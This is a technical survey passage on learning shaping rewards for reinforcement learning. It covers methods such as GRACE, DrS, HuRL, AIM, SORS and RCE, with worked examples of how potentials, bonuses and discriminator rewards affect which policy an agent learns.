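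New agents trained with the evolved potential matched or beat the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. On Ant, they scored thousands of points more than agents trained on the ordinary IRL reward. They still outperformed agents trained with IRL++ alone when the environment replaced 5% of their actions with random ones, and when the robots had limbs of different lengths.

The search takes 19,200 training runs, most of them cut short. Sapora and colleagues say that on a real robot it would probably take more training than it saves. It makes sense when the search can run in an inexpensive simulator and only the final training takes place in the real world. The search also takes the learned reward as given, including any mistakes in it.

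### Writing the reward as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward network with a Python function written by a language model. The model is given some expert trajectories and some random ones, and writes a first set of reward functions. An evolutionary search then improves them by scoring each function with AIRL's classification objective, picking good ones as parents, and prompting the model to rewrite them. Each prompt includes the parent's code and examples it misclassified.

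In BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, GRACE finished the reward before any agent trained on it, so all its results there test a frozen reward. The table compares GRACE's success rates on some of the levels with those of GAIL and of an agent trained by PPO on the true, sparse reward.

| Level | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
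| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| PickupLoc | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| OpenMatchingDoor | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Multi-task | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

The gap between GAIL and GRACE overstates the benefit of writing the reward as code, because GRACE's functions received the grid as a table of object types and colours, while GAIL's discriminator received images. For both methods, Sapora and colleagues used only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example, because these episodes end on success. GRACE was therefore in effect learning to recognise a completed task, which is easier than working out everything the expert cared about.

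A reward function that recognises success correctly can still be hard to learn from. On OpenTwoDoors, agents trained on the first version of the reward got stuck. The researchers then showed the model whole expert trajectories with the reward at each step and asked for a version that rises steadily along them. Agents trained on the new version solved the level. The rewritten reward may not be potential-based, so the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that it keeps the same optimal policy, but a person can read the code and check it.

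In the tests on simulated robots, GRACE could revise the reward up to ten times using data from the learner, so these results are a different kind of evidence. On Ant, GRACE's agents averaged 5,707 or 6,085 points depending on the language model, against 4,308 for AIRL. On Humanoid, they averaged 5,809 or 5,921, against 6,512 for AIRL. Sapora and colleagues think the language models have trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state, and they name high-dimensional observations as the method's main limitation.

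### Labelling by success instead of by author

A discriminator trained to tell the expert's data from the learner's can no longer do so once the learner is as good as the expert. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) instead trains a classifier to separate successful trajectories from failed ones, regardless of who produced them, using the environment's sparse reward to label them. Demonstrations can be added to the successes but are optional. DrS stores the learner's early failures, so the two classes remain different however good the learner gets.

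Suppose the classifier trains on equal amounts of successful and failed data. Its ideal raw score in a state, before any conversion to a probability, is then

log(frequency among successes / frequency among failures).

The score is near zero at the start of an episode, which successful and failed attempts share, and rises in states that successful attempts reach more often, so an agent can follow it towards the goal. The policy isn't trained to fool the classifier, so Mu and colleagues don't regard the method as adversarial.

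A single classifier is too weak for a long task, so DrS divides the task into stages. A programmer writes simple yes-or-no checks, called stage indicators, that determine which stage a state belongs to. For the robot arm and the cup, a state belongs to stage 0 until the gripper holds the cup, to stage 1 while it does, and to stage 2 once the cup stands on the shelf.

1. Run the policy and give every trajectory the number of the highest stage it reached. An attempt that picks up the cup and drops it gets a 1.
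2. Train a separate classifier D_k for each stage k except the last. Trajectories that got beyond stage k are its positive examples, and those that didn't are its negative ones. The dropped cup is a positive example for D₀ and a negative one for D₁.
3. Reward each step by the state s′ it leads to. If s′ is in stage k, the reward is

R(s′) = k + (1/3) tanh(D_k(s′)).

4. Improve the policy on this reward with SAC, and repeat.

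Here D_k is the raw score, which can be any number, and tanh maps it to between −1 and 1. If a state is three times as frequent among the trajectories that went further, its ideal raw score is log 3. Since tanh(log 3) = 0.8, its reward is k + 0.8/3, or about k + 0.267. Rewards lie between −0.333 and 0.333 before the grasp, and between 0.667 and 1.333 while the gripper holds the cup. Every state in a later stage has a higher reward than any state in an earlier one. This would also hold with any factor below 1/2 in place of 1/3.

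The formula is not a difference of potentials, and it can create termination bias. Mu and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.8, so an arm that holds the cup forever collects at least 0.667/(1 − 0.8) = 3.33. If the episode ended as soon as the cup stood on the shelf, the arm would get a single reward of 2 for finishing, less than it gets for holding the cup. If the episode continues, leaving the cup on the shelf is worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. Anyone who uses this reward should therefore let episodes continue after success, or add the value of the time after the end to the final reward.

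### What DrS's rewards could do on new objects

Mu and colleagues tested DrS on three families of tasks from ManiSkill, a robot simulator. In each family, they learned a reward while training an agent on one set of objects, then froze the reward and used it to train a new agent on different objects.

| Family | Objects for learning the reward | New objects | Stage indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-Place | 74 | about 1,600 | object grasped; object at the goal; everything at rest |
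| Turn Faucet | 10 | 50 | handle moving; handle at the target angle |
| Open Cabinet Door | 4 | 6 | handle grasped; door open far enough; door at rest |

DrS also received 100 demonstrations for each of the first two families and 200 for the third, all from a trained agent. In all three families, new agents learned faster and succeeded more often with DrS's reward than with the stage number k alone. On Pick-and-Place and Turn Faucet, they did about as well as agents trained on the simulator's hand-written dense reward. Agents trained on two other learned rewards never succeeded. One of these rewards came from a classifier that separates successful final states from all other states, and the other from a classifier trained only on stored data. Nearly all of the more than 1,000 new variants belong to Pick-and-Place, so the evidence for cabinet doors is much weaker.

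Another experiment on Pick-and-Place tests the method's two ideas separately. The researchers trained GAIL on the original objects, froze its reward, and added the stage number to it, trying several weightings. They also ran DrS without stages, using a single classifier to separate success from failure. Both versions reached about the same success rate as full DrS while learning the reward, but neither reward could train an agent on the new objects.

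GAIL's failure is expected, because a discriminator that has gone flat leaves the new agent with little more than the stage number. The failure of DrS without stages is more surprising, because labels based on success keep the classifier informative, but this was not enough in a long task. With two stages instead of three, new agents did learn, but more slowly. The exact stage definitions mattered less, and counting an object as placed within 5 or 10 centimetres of the goal, instead of the original 2.5, made little difference.

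Mu and colleagues didn't test AIRL, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would have failed as well. They extend their criticism to adversarial imitation in general, but AIRL's g remains informative at convergence.

DrS needs a success signal in the task where it learns the reward, and someone has to write the stage indicators. For the cabinet doors, the indicators take only seven lines of code, while the hand-written dense reward has over a hundred lines and more than 20 adjustable numbers, and took its designers over a month. On a real robot, the indicators would need tactile sensors or cameras.

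The drawback of DrS is that it doesn't recover the expert's purpose. The operator may always have kept the cup upright, but if the sensor doesn't register this, an arm that spills the contents on the way to the shelf still produces a successful trajectory, and its states become positive examples alongside the operator's. More demonstrations wouldn't fix this, because the label depends only on the outcome.

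### Dense rewards from videos and synthetic failures

Two methods from 2026 still reward progress but train the reward before reinforcement learning begins. A new agent then reaches states that were not in the reward model's training data, and may receive high rewards there by accident. The classifier trained only on stored data failed for this reason.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, use 30 expert demonstrations per task and no hand-written stage indicators. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, cuts the demonstration videos into stages. A smaller network learns to recognise the current stage, and another estimates progress p within it, from 0 to 1. With K stages numbered from 0, the reward in stage k is

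k/K + p/K,

and it is 1 on success. This is DrS's staircase on a different scale, except that the end of one stage can be worth as much as the start of the next.

The training target for p is the fraction of the stage's time that has passed in the expert's video, so an expert appears to make progress even while pausing. The models are trained on hardly any failures apart from reversed stretches of video and five short random runs per task, so the method, STDR, relies on safeguards. It returns to stage 0 if the images look unlike the training data, sets p to 0 if their features are too far from the expert's, and lets the stage advance past a grasp only after a separate check that the gripper is holding something. Yang and colleagues trained agents from scratch on 14 simulated tasks. They report higher success rates and faster learning than with several alternatives, and results as good as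 or better than those from hand-written dense rewards on some of the harder tasks.

Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, produce the missing failures deliberately. A program carries out pick-and-place tasks in a simulator and disrupts some of them by switching off collision avoidance so that the arm hits something, shifting the grasp so that the gripper closes on air, or twisting the arm in transit so that the object falls. The reward label rises until the failure and then decays. In some episodes the arm recovers from a collision, and the label rises again. Together with data from other collections, these make up 27,000 episodes for training and testing a vision-language model that estimates progress at every step.

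On held-out episodes, DenseReward's average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.230 for the best of seven other models. DenseReward had an advantage in this comparison because the test labels follow the same conventions as its training labels. On episodes from DROID, a collection of real robot recordings, its error was 0.259, which was still the lowest but more than three times its overall average.

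A low prediction error doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn from the reward. Fang and colleagues tested whether one could by fine-tuning a pretrained robot policy with PPO. They kept the simulator's reward of 1 for success and added the model's score after every five steps, multiplied by 5 and divided by the maximum episode length. These additions total at most 1 per episode, so before discounting, an arm that hovers near the goal without finishing can't earn more than one that succeeds. The policy did at least as well with the added scores as with the success reward alone.

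## Learning a shaping reward for a given goal

When the extrinsic reward already defines success, a learned signal only has to help the agent succeed sooner. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which lets an agent look only one step ahead. However, most learning algorithms look much further ahead, so they may gain little from even a very good potential.

### Shortening the horizon

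Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, explain why. An ordinary algorithm that receives a shaped reward keeps its original discount factor, so it still tries to trace the effects of each action far into the future, although the potential already summarises them. Their method, HuRL, therefore lowers the discount factor too. It takes a guess h of the optimal value function and a number λ between 0 and 1, and trains the agent with discount factor λγ on the reward

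r + (1 − λ)γh(s′).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original task, while at λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and uses h to estimate all later reward. If h contains the corridor's optimal values, a step right from cell 2 scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a step left scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the agent correctly moves right without looking further ahead.

An agent with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. This horizon is 100 steps for γ = 0.99, but only about 17 once λ = 0.95 reduces the discount factor to 0.94. Cheng and colleagues note that the amount of data needed grows at least with the square of the horizon, so even a modestly shorter horizon can save a lot of data.

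However, an inaccurate h introduces bias, although adding a constant to h does no harm. If h is otherwise within ε of the optimal value in every state, the bias reduces the return by at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)², which is about 30ε for γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. HuRL raises λ towards 1 during training, so the agent ends up optimising the original task.

An h that is too low is safer than one that is too high, provided that every state has an action for which the expected value of r + γh(s′) is at least h(s). Any policy's value function meets this condition, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that h is a good guess. In a chain of ten states, the values of a policy that moves at random made a good h because they rose and fell with the optimal values. The values of a short-sighted policy made a bad h, although that policy earned more from the starting state.

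Cheng and colleagues compared HuRL with ordinary potential-based shaping, using SAC as the learning algorithm and 30 training runs per method. In a sparse-reward task where an arm has to reach a point, they based h on the distance to the goal. SAC struggled both with and without shaping, while HuRL solved the task much faster. On four simulated robots with dense rewards, they fitted h to the returns of policies saved from earlier training on the same task. Here SAC did worse with shaping than without it. They attribute this to SAC's sensitivity to the scale of rewards and to the fact that shaping leaves the horizon unchanged.

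HuRL's gain was small on HalfCheetah, and on Swimmer it may have settled on a worse policy. It also had two extra settings that the researchers tuned for each task. But an experiment on Hopper supports their explanation. The best λ was about 0.95, and performance dropped when they raised it above 0.98, even though a higher λ reduces the bias.

### Ruling out parts of the environment

A good guess of the optimal values can also reduce the data an agent needs by showing where it need not explore. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a modified version of UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The proof assumes a guess Ṽ and a factor β ≥ 1 such that the true optimal value never exceeds βṼ. The modified algorithm uses Ṽ to scale the exploration bonus and caps its value estimates at βṼ, but does not add Ṽ to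 the reward.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a maze, where the best achievable return is 10, and the guess for the first cell on the left is 5. With β = 1.5, no return from that cell can exceed 7.5. Once the agent has gone left often enough to be sure where the step leads, it can stop going left, and it never has to explore the cells behind that one. With β = 2.5, the cap is 12.5, which is above 10, so the agent can't rule out going left.

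The number of visits needed to drop an action is at most of the order of (βṼ_max/Δ)², where Ṽ_max is the largest guess and Δ is the gap between the best return and the cap, here 2.5. Narrow gaps therefore require many visits. After that, the main term in the bound on regret (the total return lost while learning) grows with the square root of the number of remaining states. Ruling out three quarters of the states halves this term. The dependence on the episode length H also improves, from H² to HβṼ_max.

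The size of the saving depends on the environment. In simulations, Gupta and colleagues multiplied the true optimal values by random factors to get imperfect guesses. These guesses helped a lot in a corridor that ran both ways from the start, where half the states were irrelevant, but much less in a corridor that ran only one way. Capping the value estimates usually helped more than scaling the bonus.

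The theorem covers an algorithm that counts visits to a finite set of states, so it doesn't guarantee a similar benefit when someone adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and trains a neural network. Gupta and colleagues also observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly write heuristic rewards that may change the optimal policy.

### The level of the potential

Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding the potential to the agent's initial Q-values and training on the original reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* concludes from this that the same potential can help or fail depending on the initial Q-values.

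If all Q-values start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's value only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. In the corridor with the ideal potential, a step left from cell 2 earns −0.171. If Q₀ = −2, the threshold is −0.2, so this wrong step raises its action's value and the agent repeats it. If Q₀ = 1, the threshold is 0.1, so even correct steps lower their actions' values and the agent has to keep trying every action. Initial Q-values also mattered in the paper's experiment on a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal values as the potential. Agents that started at 0 converged quickly, while those that started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

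The initial outputs of a neural network are hard to control, so the paper shifts the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the reward of every non-terminal step by b. Choosing b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the task's usual reward per step, puts the threshold in the right place without changing how the non-terminal states rank by potential. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill and every step gives a reward of −1, the predicted value, b = 1, produced the most reliable agents.

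The shift has a drawback in tasks with terminal states. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.95 and the Q-values start at 0. Then b = 1, and every non-terminal potential drops by 20. A terminal state must keep a potential of 0, so the agent gets a bonus of about 20 for entering one. The bonus doesn't change the optimal policy, but it attracts an agent early in training to any ending. In the grid experiments, the bonus also applied when an episode reached its limit of 250 steps, and some agents kept returning to the cell where that had happened.

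Even a well-placed potential can penalise slow progress. If Φ(s) = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential to 0.504 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.5 ≈ −0.001. When Φ(s) is positive, a step earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. This matters for robots, which may take many small steps per second.

### Potentials that change, and potentials at the end

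Ng and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed potential, but a potential learned alongside the policy keeps changing. Suppose cell 1 has a potential of 1 when the agent enters it, so the agent gains 0.9 × 1. If an update lowers the potential to 0.5 before the agent leaves, the agent loses only half of what it gained, and the terms no longer cancel. Subtracting the potential that was in force when the agent arrived makes them cancel again, however the potential changes in between. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that changing potentials can preserve the optimal policy, although the equivalence with initial Q-values no longer holds.

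Algorithms that reuse old data can instead recalculate each stored reward with the latest potential. All the rewards the agent trains on at any moment then use the same potential, so shaping doesn't change the optimal policy. But shaping lowers each Q-value by the potential of its state, so whenever the potential changes, the Q-values are wrong by the amount of the change until the agent relearns them.

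The potential must still be zero at terminal states, as Marek Grześ showed for episodic tasks in 2017. This includes the last state of an episode cut short by a time limit, if the agent treats the cut as a real ending. If the agent instead counts the estimated future value of that state, its potential need not be zero. A learned potential won't automatically be zero at the goal, and the method described next deliberately raises it there.

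### A target that no policy can match

GAIL trains an agent to match the expert's behaviour, which the agent can in principle reproduce. Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation (AIM), by Durugkar and colleagues, instead uses a target distribution that puts all its probability on the goal state. An agent that starts anywhere else can never match this distribution because it has to pass through other states first, so it can only get closer to the distribution by spending less time away from the goal.

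An ordinary discriminator can't measure how close the agent is to the goal. Until the agent reaches the goal, none of the states it visits occur in the target distribution, so the ideal output is 0 for all of them, however close they are. AIM therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the agent's state distribution and the target distribution are.

Straight-line distance would be misleading if there is a wall in between. AIM defines the distance d(s) from a state to the goal as the average number of steps the current policy needs to get there. Because the target is a single state, the Wasserstein distance is then just the average of d over the states the agent visits, with discounting. An agent that walks straight down the corridor is 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 steps away, which gives

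0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 1) = 0.905,

where the factor 0.1 = 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. If the trip took six steps, the distance would be 1.783.

Estimating d directly is as hard as evaluating a policy. AIM uses a standard duality result instead, according to which the Wasserstein distance is the largest possible value of

f(goal) − average of f over the visited states,

for functions f that change by no more than the distance between any two states. With distance counted in steps, it suffices that f changes by at most 1 per step on average. In the corridor, the best f is −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 for cells 0 to 4, minus the number of steps still to go. Putting these numbers into the formula gives 0.905 again.

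AIM's discriminator is a neural network f(s, g) that takes a state and a goal and can output any number. It minimises

L = E[−f(g, g) + f(s, g)] + λE[max(|f(s, g) − f(s′, g)| − 1, 0)²].

The first part raises f at the goal and lowers it where the agent has been. The second part, with weight λ, penalises any recorded step on which f changes by more than 1. The policy then trains to reach states with a high f, the discriminator trains on the new data, and the two steps repeat.

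Because the goal is known, f can rise at the goal before the agent has reached it. This gives AIM an advantage over methods that need a first success. However, Durugkar and colleagues' proof that the limit per step is sufficient assumes that the policy reaches the goal. Until then, no recorded steps connect the explored region to the goal, and the direction in which f rises depends on how the network generalises.

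Their main theorem is that, if the dynamics are deterministic, the policy that minimises the Wasserstein distance is also optimal for the sparse reward. Both objectives then depend only on the number of steps to the goal, and both improve with fewer steps. With random outcomes, the optimal policies can differ. Suppose one route always takes 4 steps and another takes 1 or 8 with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the second route has the higher average return under the sparse reward (0.739 against 0.729), but the first has the lower Wasserstein distance (0.905 against 1.487) because the distance penalises variation in the arrival time.

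### Two rewards from the same potential

AIM's f can become a reward in two ways. One is potential-based shaping of the task's own reward,

r + γf(s′, g) − f(s, g).

This shaping reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics and for any f, even a badly trained one, as long as f is zero at the goal when the episode ends there. The loss doesn't ensure that f is zero at the goal, because adding a constant to f doesn't change the loss. Subtracting f(g, g) from f in every state makes it zero there.

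Durugkar and colleagues chose the other reward for their experiments,

f(s′, g) − b,

where b is the largest value of f. They report that both work in practice and that this one varies less. It replaces the task's reward instead of adding to it, so the shaping theorem doesn't apply. If f is exactly minus the number of steps to go and the dynamics are deterministic, the best policy is still the shortest path. An inaccurate f can spoil this even if it obeys the limit of 1 per step. Suppose f is 0 at the goal, −1 in cell 3 and −0.05 in cells 1 and 2. Walking from cell 2 to the goal then costs 1, while moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever costs only 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. With the potential-based reward, the same f would leave walking to the goal as the best policy.

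Further training should correct such an error, because the loss lowers f wherever the agent lingers. But this correction depends on continued training, so a frozen reward may keep the error.

### AIM in a grid world and on the Fetch robot

In a 10-by-10 grid, the agent had to walk around a room and enter it by the door. After 100 updates, an agent trained with AIM's reward had learned to do this, while an agent trained with the sparse reward had not. Agents trained with several other exploration rewards failed even with up to five times as much interaction. AIM also learned a sensible reward when wind pushed the agent off course and when the grid's edges wrapped around. In the wrap-around grid, a version of AIM with the usual smoothness penalty, which treats states as close if their coordinates are close, learned a reward that did not reflect the real distances.

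The Fetch experiments covered four tasks, with six training runs each. All agents also used hindsight experience replay (HER), which relabels a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever state it reached. On three tasks, agents learned faster with AIM than with the sparse reward, and their learning curves were close to those of agents trained with a hand-made reward, the negative distance to the goal. On Slide, agents learned similarly with all three rewards. In that task the arm strikes an object that then slides towards the goal, so the outcome depends on the strike, and a dense reward afterwards doesn't help much.

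Durugkar and colleagues also compared the odds of success (successes divided by failures) at a fixed point in training. The table shows their results converted to ratios, where 1 means no difference.

| Comparison | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM / sparse reward | 24 | 129 | 27 | 1.8 |
| AIM plus task reward / sparse reward | 116 | 204 | 111 | 2.0 |
| AIM / hand-made reward | 0.007 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.2 |
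| AIM plus task reward / hand-made reward | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.4 |

Every advantage over the sparse reward is statistically significant, including the small one on Slide. The paper states that AIM matches the hand-made reward on three of the four tasks, but the tests support this only when AIM is combined with the task reward. AIM alone did significantly worse on Reach and on pick and place. Odds ratios can look large when both agents nearly always succeed, since success rates of 99% and 96% differ by a factor of about 4 in odds. The figure for Reach comes from very early in training, after 2,000 steps.

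AIM's agent also made twice as many gradient updates per step as the sparse-reward agent and used a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.95. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a shorter horizon can itself speed up learning when the reward is informative. Some of AIM's gain over the sparse reward may therefore come from these settings, although the AIM researchers tuned the sparse-reward agent more thoroughly than their own.

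GAIL did as well as AIM on Slide and worse on the other three tasks, but this version of GAIL had no expert demonstrations. It used the agent's own trajectories instead, relabelled with the goals they happened to reach. If the arm wanders around the table before ending up somewhere, relabelling turns the whole detour into an expert example of how to get there. The discriminator then rewards the agent for moving as it already does. GAIL's usual positive reward would also encourage the arm to delay in tasks that end on success. The comparison shows that relabelling isn't a good substitute for an expert, but it leaves open how AIM would compare with GAIL trained on competent demonstrations.

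### Ranking attempts by their outcome

AIM needs to know the goal state. Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, require only the sparse reward itself. Their method, SORS, collects the agent's trajectories and picks pairs of them. It then trains a dense reward to give the higher total to whichever trajectory did better under the sparse reward. If the learned totals are R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that trajectory 1 is the better one is

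exp(R₁)/[exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give 0.73. Training raises the reward of steps that are common in good trajectories and rare in bad ones. The policy trains only on the learned reward, which new trajectories keep updating.

Memarian and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies in a deterministic environment if they rank all trajectories in the same order. When outcomes are random, two rewards can rank trajectories the same way and still have different optimal policies. Suppose an agent can take a certain return of 0.6 or toss a fair coin for a return of 1 or 0. The certain return is better because the coin toss averages 0.5. A second reward that changes 0.6 to 0.1 keeps the order but makes the coin toss better.

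The condition is also too strict for its purpose. It covers trajectories of every length, including single steps, and it requires trajectories that tie under the sparse reward to tie under the learned one. If the sparse reward is 0 on every step but the last, a reward that meets the condition must give all the earlier steps the same value, so it is no more informative than the original. The proof would still work with a weaker condition that compares only complete trajectories from the same state. Dense rewards can satisfy that condition, and potential-based shaping does. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly meet the theorem's assumptions.

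They considered using the learned reward as a potential, which would have preserved the optimal policy, but decided against it. Potential-based shaping is equivalent to choosing initial Q-values, and their effect can fade as the agent keeps learning. Replacing the reward keeps the guidance in place but no longer guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same.

The tests used six simulated robot tasks in which the agent received the usual dense reward only as a sum every 20 steps. Over five runs per task, SORS learned faster than SAC with the delayed reward on all six, and about as fast as SAC with the original dense reward on all but HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, it found a better policy than SAC did with the dense reward. These sums can rank almost any two trajectories, but a sensor that reads 1 on success and 0 otherwise cannot rank one failure above another, so SORS would have nothing to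 learn from until the agent first succeeded.

### Learning from examples of success

Someone may be unable to demonstrate a task but have pictures of the result. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, train an agent using only examples of successful outcomes like these. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), learns a classifier C(s, a) instead of a reward. The classifier directly estimates whether taking action a in state s will lead to success later.

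The difficulty is that nobody has labelled which actions lead to success. RCE gets the labels from its own predictions. For success examples, the target is 1. For an ordinary step, it looks at the odds w = C/(1 − C) at the next state and action, and sets the target to

γw/(1 + γw).

If w = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the target is 0.45/1.45 = 0.31, or odds of 0.45. The odds shrink by the factor γ with every step away from success. Suppose cell 4 is the only success state in the corridor and the agent stays there after arriving. The correct odds are then 1 in cell 4, 0.9 for stepping right from cell 3 and 0.81 for stepping right from cell 2. These odds are proportional to the corridor's optimal values, so RCE in effect learns a value function, which would make a good potential.

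If 90 of 100 example pictures of success show the cup at the left end of the shelf, the left end may be a better place for it, or the person who took the pictures may simply prefer it. To tell which, we would need to know how often that person tried each place, and the pictures don't show this. RCE's standard version assumes that the person visited states as often as they occur in the agent's data. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a person who tidies things onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. Under this assumption, the robot would learn that high shelves are better. They also derive a version that optimises for the worst case over all possible visiting habits.

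They report that RCE outperformed AIRL, DAC and several other methods, and that it solved tasks none of the others could, such as picking up a hammer and driving in a nail. AIRL and DAC were designed for whole demonstrations, so a setting with only examples of outcomes favours RCE. RCE also has no separate extrinsic reward to correct errors in the examples, so if they misrepresent success, the agent learns to pursue the wrong outcome.

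### Guidance that stays out of the final objective

AIM's best results came from adding its reward to the task's reward, but such sums carry a risk. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, warn that an agent may not notice it has completed the task if the added reward is too large or keeps changing. Their algorithm, IRPO, uses the extra rewards only to explore:

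1. Make several copies of the current policy and train each briefly on a different extra reward.
2. Measure how well each copy does on the extrinsic reward.
3. Work backwards through the copies' training updates to find how the original policy should change so that its copies end up with more extrinsic reward. The more successful copies count for more.

The copy that earns the most extrinsic reward becomes the final policy, so the extra rewards can be arbitrarily biased. They still limit what IRPO can find, because it can reach an optimal policy only if a few updates on one of the extra rewards lead there from some starting policy. Cho and Tran report that IRPO performs better and needs less data than several exploration methods in sparse-reward environments. Their extra rewards encourage the agent to spread out through the environment and don't come from a discriminator, so it is an open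 question whether a learned potential such as AIM's would work better.

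## Combining demonstrations with a task reward

Suppose the robot arm has both a success sensor and recordings of an operator. If the operator's method also maximizes the reward from the sensor, the recordings can only speed up training. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the recordings are used in the reward as a bonus or as a potential.

### A shortcut and a detour

In an example task with γ = 0.9, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A two-step shortcut has a return of 0.9, while the demonstrator's four-step detour has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. The two routes share only the start and the goal.

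Now add a bonus c for every demonstrated step. The shortcut still returns 0.9, while the detour returns

0.729 + c(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 0.729 + 3.439c.

The detour is the better route when c exceeds 0.171/3.439, or about 0.05. If the agent can also step backwards along the detour and the bonus exceeds 0.27, the best policy is to move back and forth forever, as it was with the bonus for steps to the right in the corridor.

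A potential behaves differently. Give the three cells in the middle of the detour a potential of 10 and every other cell 0. The four steps of the detour then earn shaping rewards of 9, −1, −1 and −10, and their discounted sum is

9 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 7.29 = 0.

The detour still returns 0.729, and a potential of 1,000 would also cancel. But the potential affects learning, because an agent that hasn't found the goal yet gets a reward of 9 for stepping onto the detour and will probably try the detour first. If the potential is very large, the agent may take a long time to discover that the shortcut is better.

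An adversarial bonus can have the same effect as c, even though it varies. Once the agent follows the detour exactly, GAIL's reward is 0.693 on each demonstrated step. The expert never takes the shortcut, so an ideal discriminator outputs 0 there as soon as the agent tries it, and the reward is 0. If GAIL's reward has a weight above 0.05/0.693, or about 0.07, in the sum, leaving the detour does not increase the agent's return.

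This is a fault only if the detour was a mistake. If the operator went around a lamp that the sensor doesn't register, the bonus keeps the arm away from the lamp, but the potential doesn't. Glazer and colleagues added a learned reward to the task reward for a similar reason. A potential is appropriate only if the task reward already covers everything that matters.

### Adding an imitation reward

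Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, add GAIL's reward to a sparse task reward. With D near 1 for the expert, their method, POfD, trains the policy on

r(s, a) − λ₁ log(1 − D(s, a)),

and updates the discriminator and the policy in turn, as GAIL does.

Kang and colleagues assume that, early in training, the expert's actions are better than the current policy's by at least δ on average, measured by long-run reward. The guaranteed improvement from an update then includes an extra δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ for γ = 0.99, minus a penalty that grows with the policy's distance from the expert. Once the agent is as good as the expert, this argument for following the expert no longer holds, and they expect the agent to explore on its own and possibly overtake the expert. But the weight λ₁ in their objective is constant, so the agent can overtake the expert only where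 the gain in task reward exceeds the loss of imitation reward. They report that POfD outperformed five other methods on simulated locomotion tasks with sparse rewards, even with few and imperfect demonstrations, and did about as well as agents trained on dense rewards.

Zhu and colleagues combined GAIL with a task reward at about the same time, in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills* (2018). Kang and colleagues call the combination a heuristic with no theory behind it. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti, 2020) lists it among the methods that implicitly assume optimal demonstrations, separately from those that phase the demonstrations out.

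*Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (Ding and colleagues, 2019) trains one policy to reach many goals by giving it the goal as an extra input. The reward combines a sparse signal for reaching the goal with a GAIL reward, which shrinks to zero during training, according to *D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023). DAPG, a method from 2018, also phases out the influence of demonstrations, but without a discriminator. It first trains the policy to copy the demonstrated actions, then continues with reinforcement learning plus an extra term that favours those actions and decays with each update. The term decays because, according to the survey *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023), the demonstrated actions are at first at least as good as the policy's own, but once the policy has caught up, the term would only bias it.

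Decaying the bonus eventually removes the conflict, but the designer has to choose how fast it decays. In the detour example, a bonus that starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 1% per round falls below 0.05 after about 140 rounds. If the agent hasn't reached the goal by then, it loses guidance it still needs. If training stops after 100 rounds, the agent ends up on the detour. Wu and colleagues object to decay schedules because of this extra design choice.

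*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (2019) replaces the penalty for differing from the expert with a soft constraint. This removes the trade-off between task reward and imitation while the policy stays within the constraint, but the constraint must be loose enough to allow the better policy. The shortcut shares no steps with the detour, so a tight constraint would rule it out.

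### A potential that depends on the action

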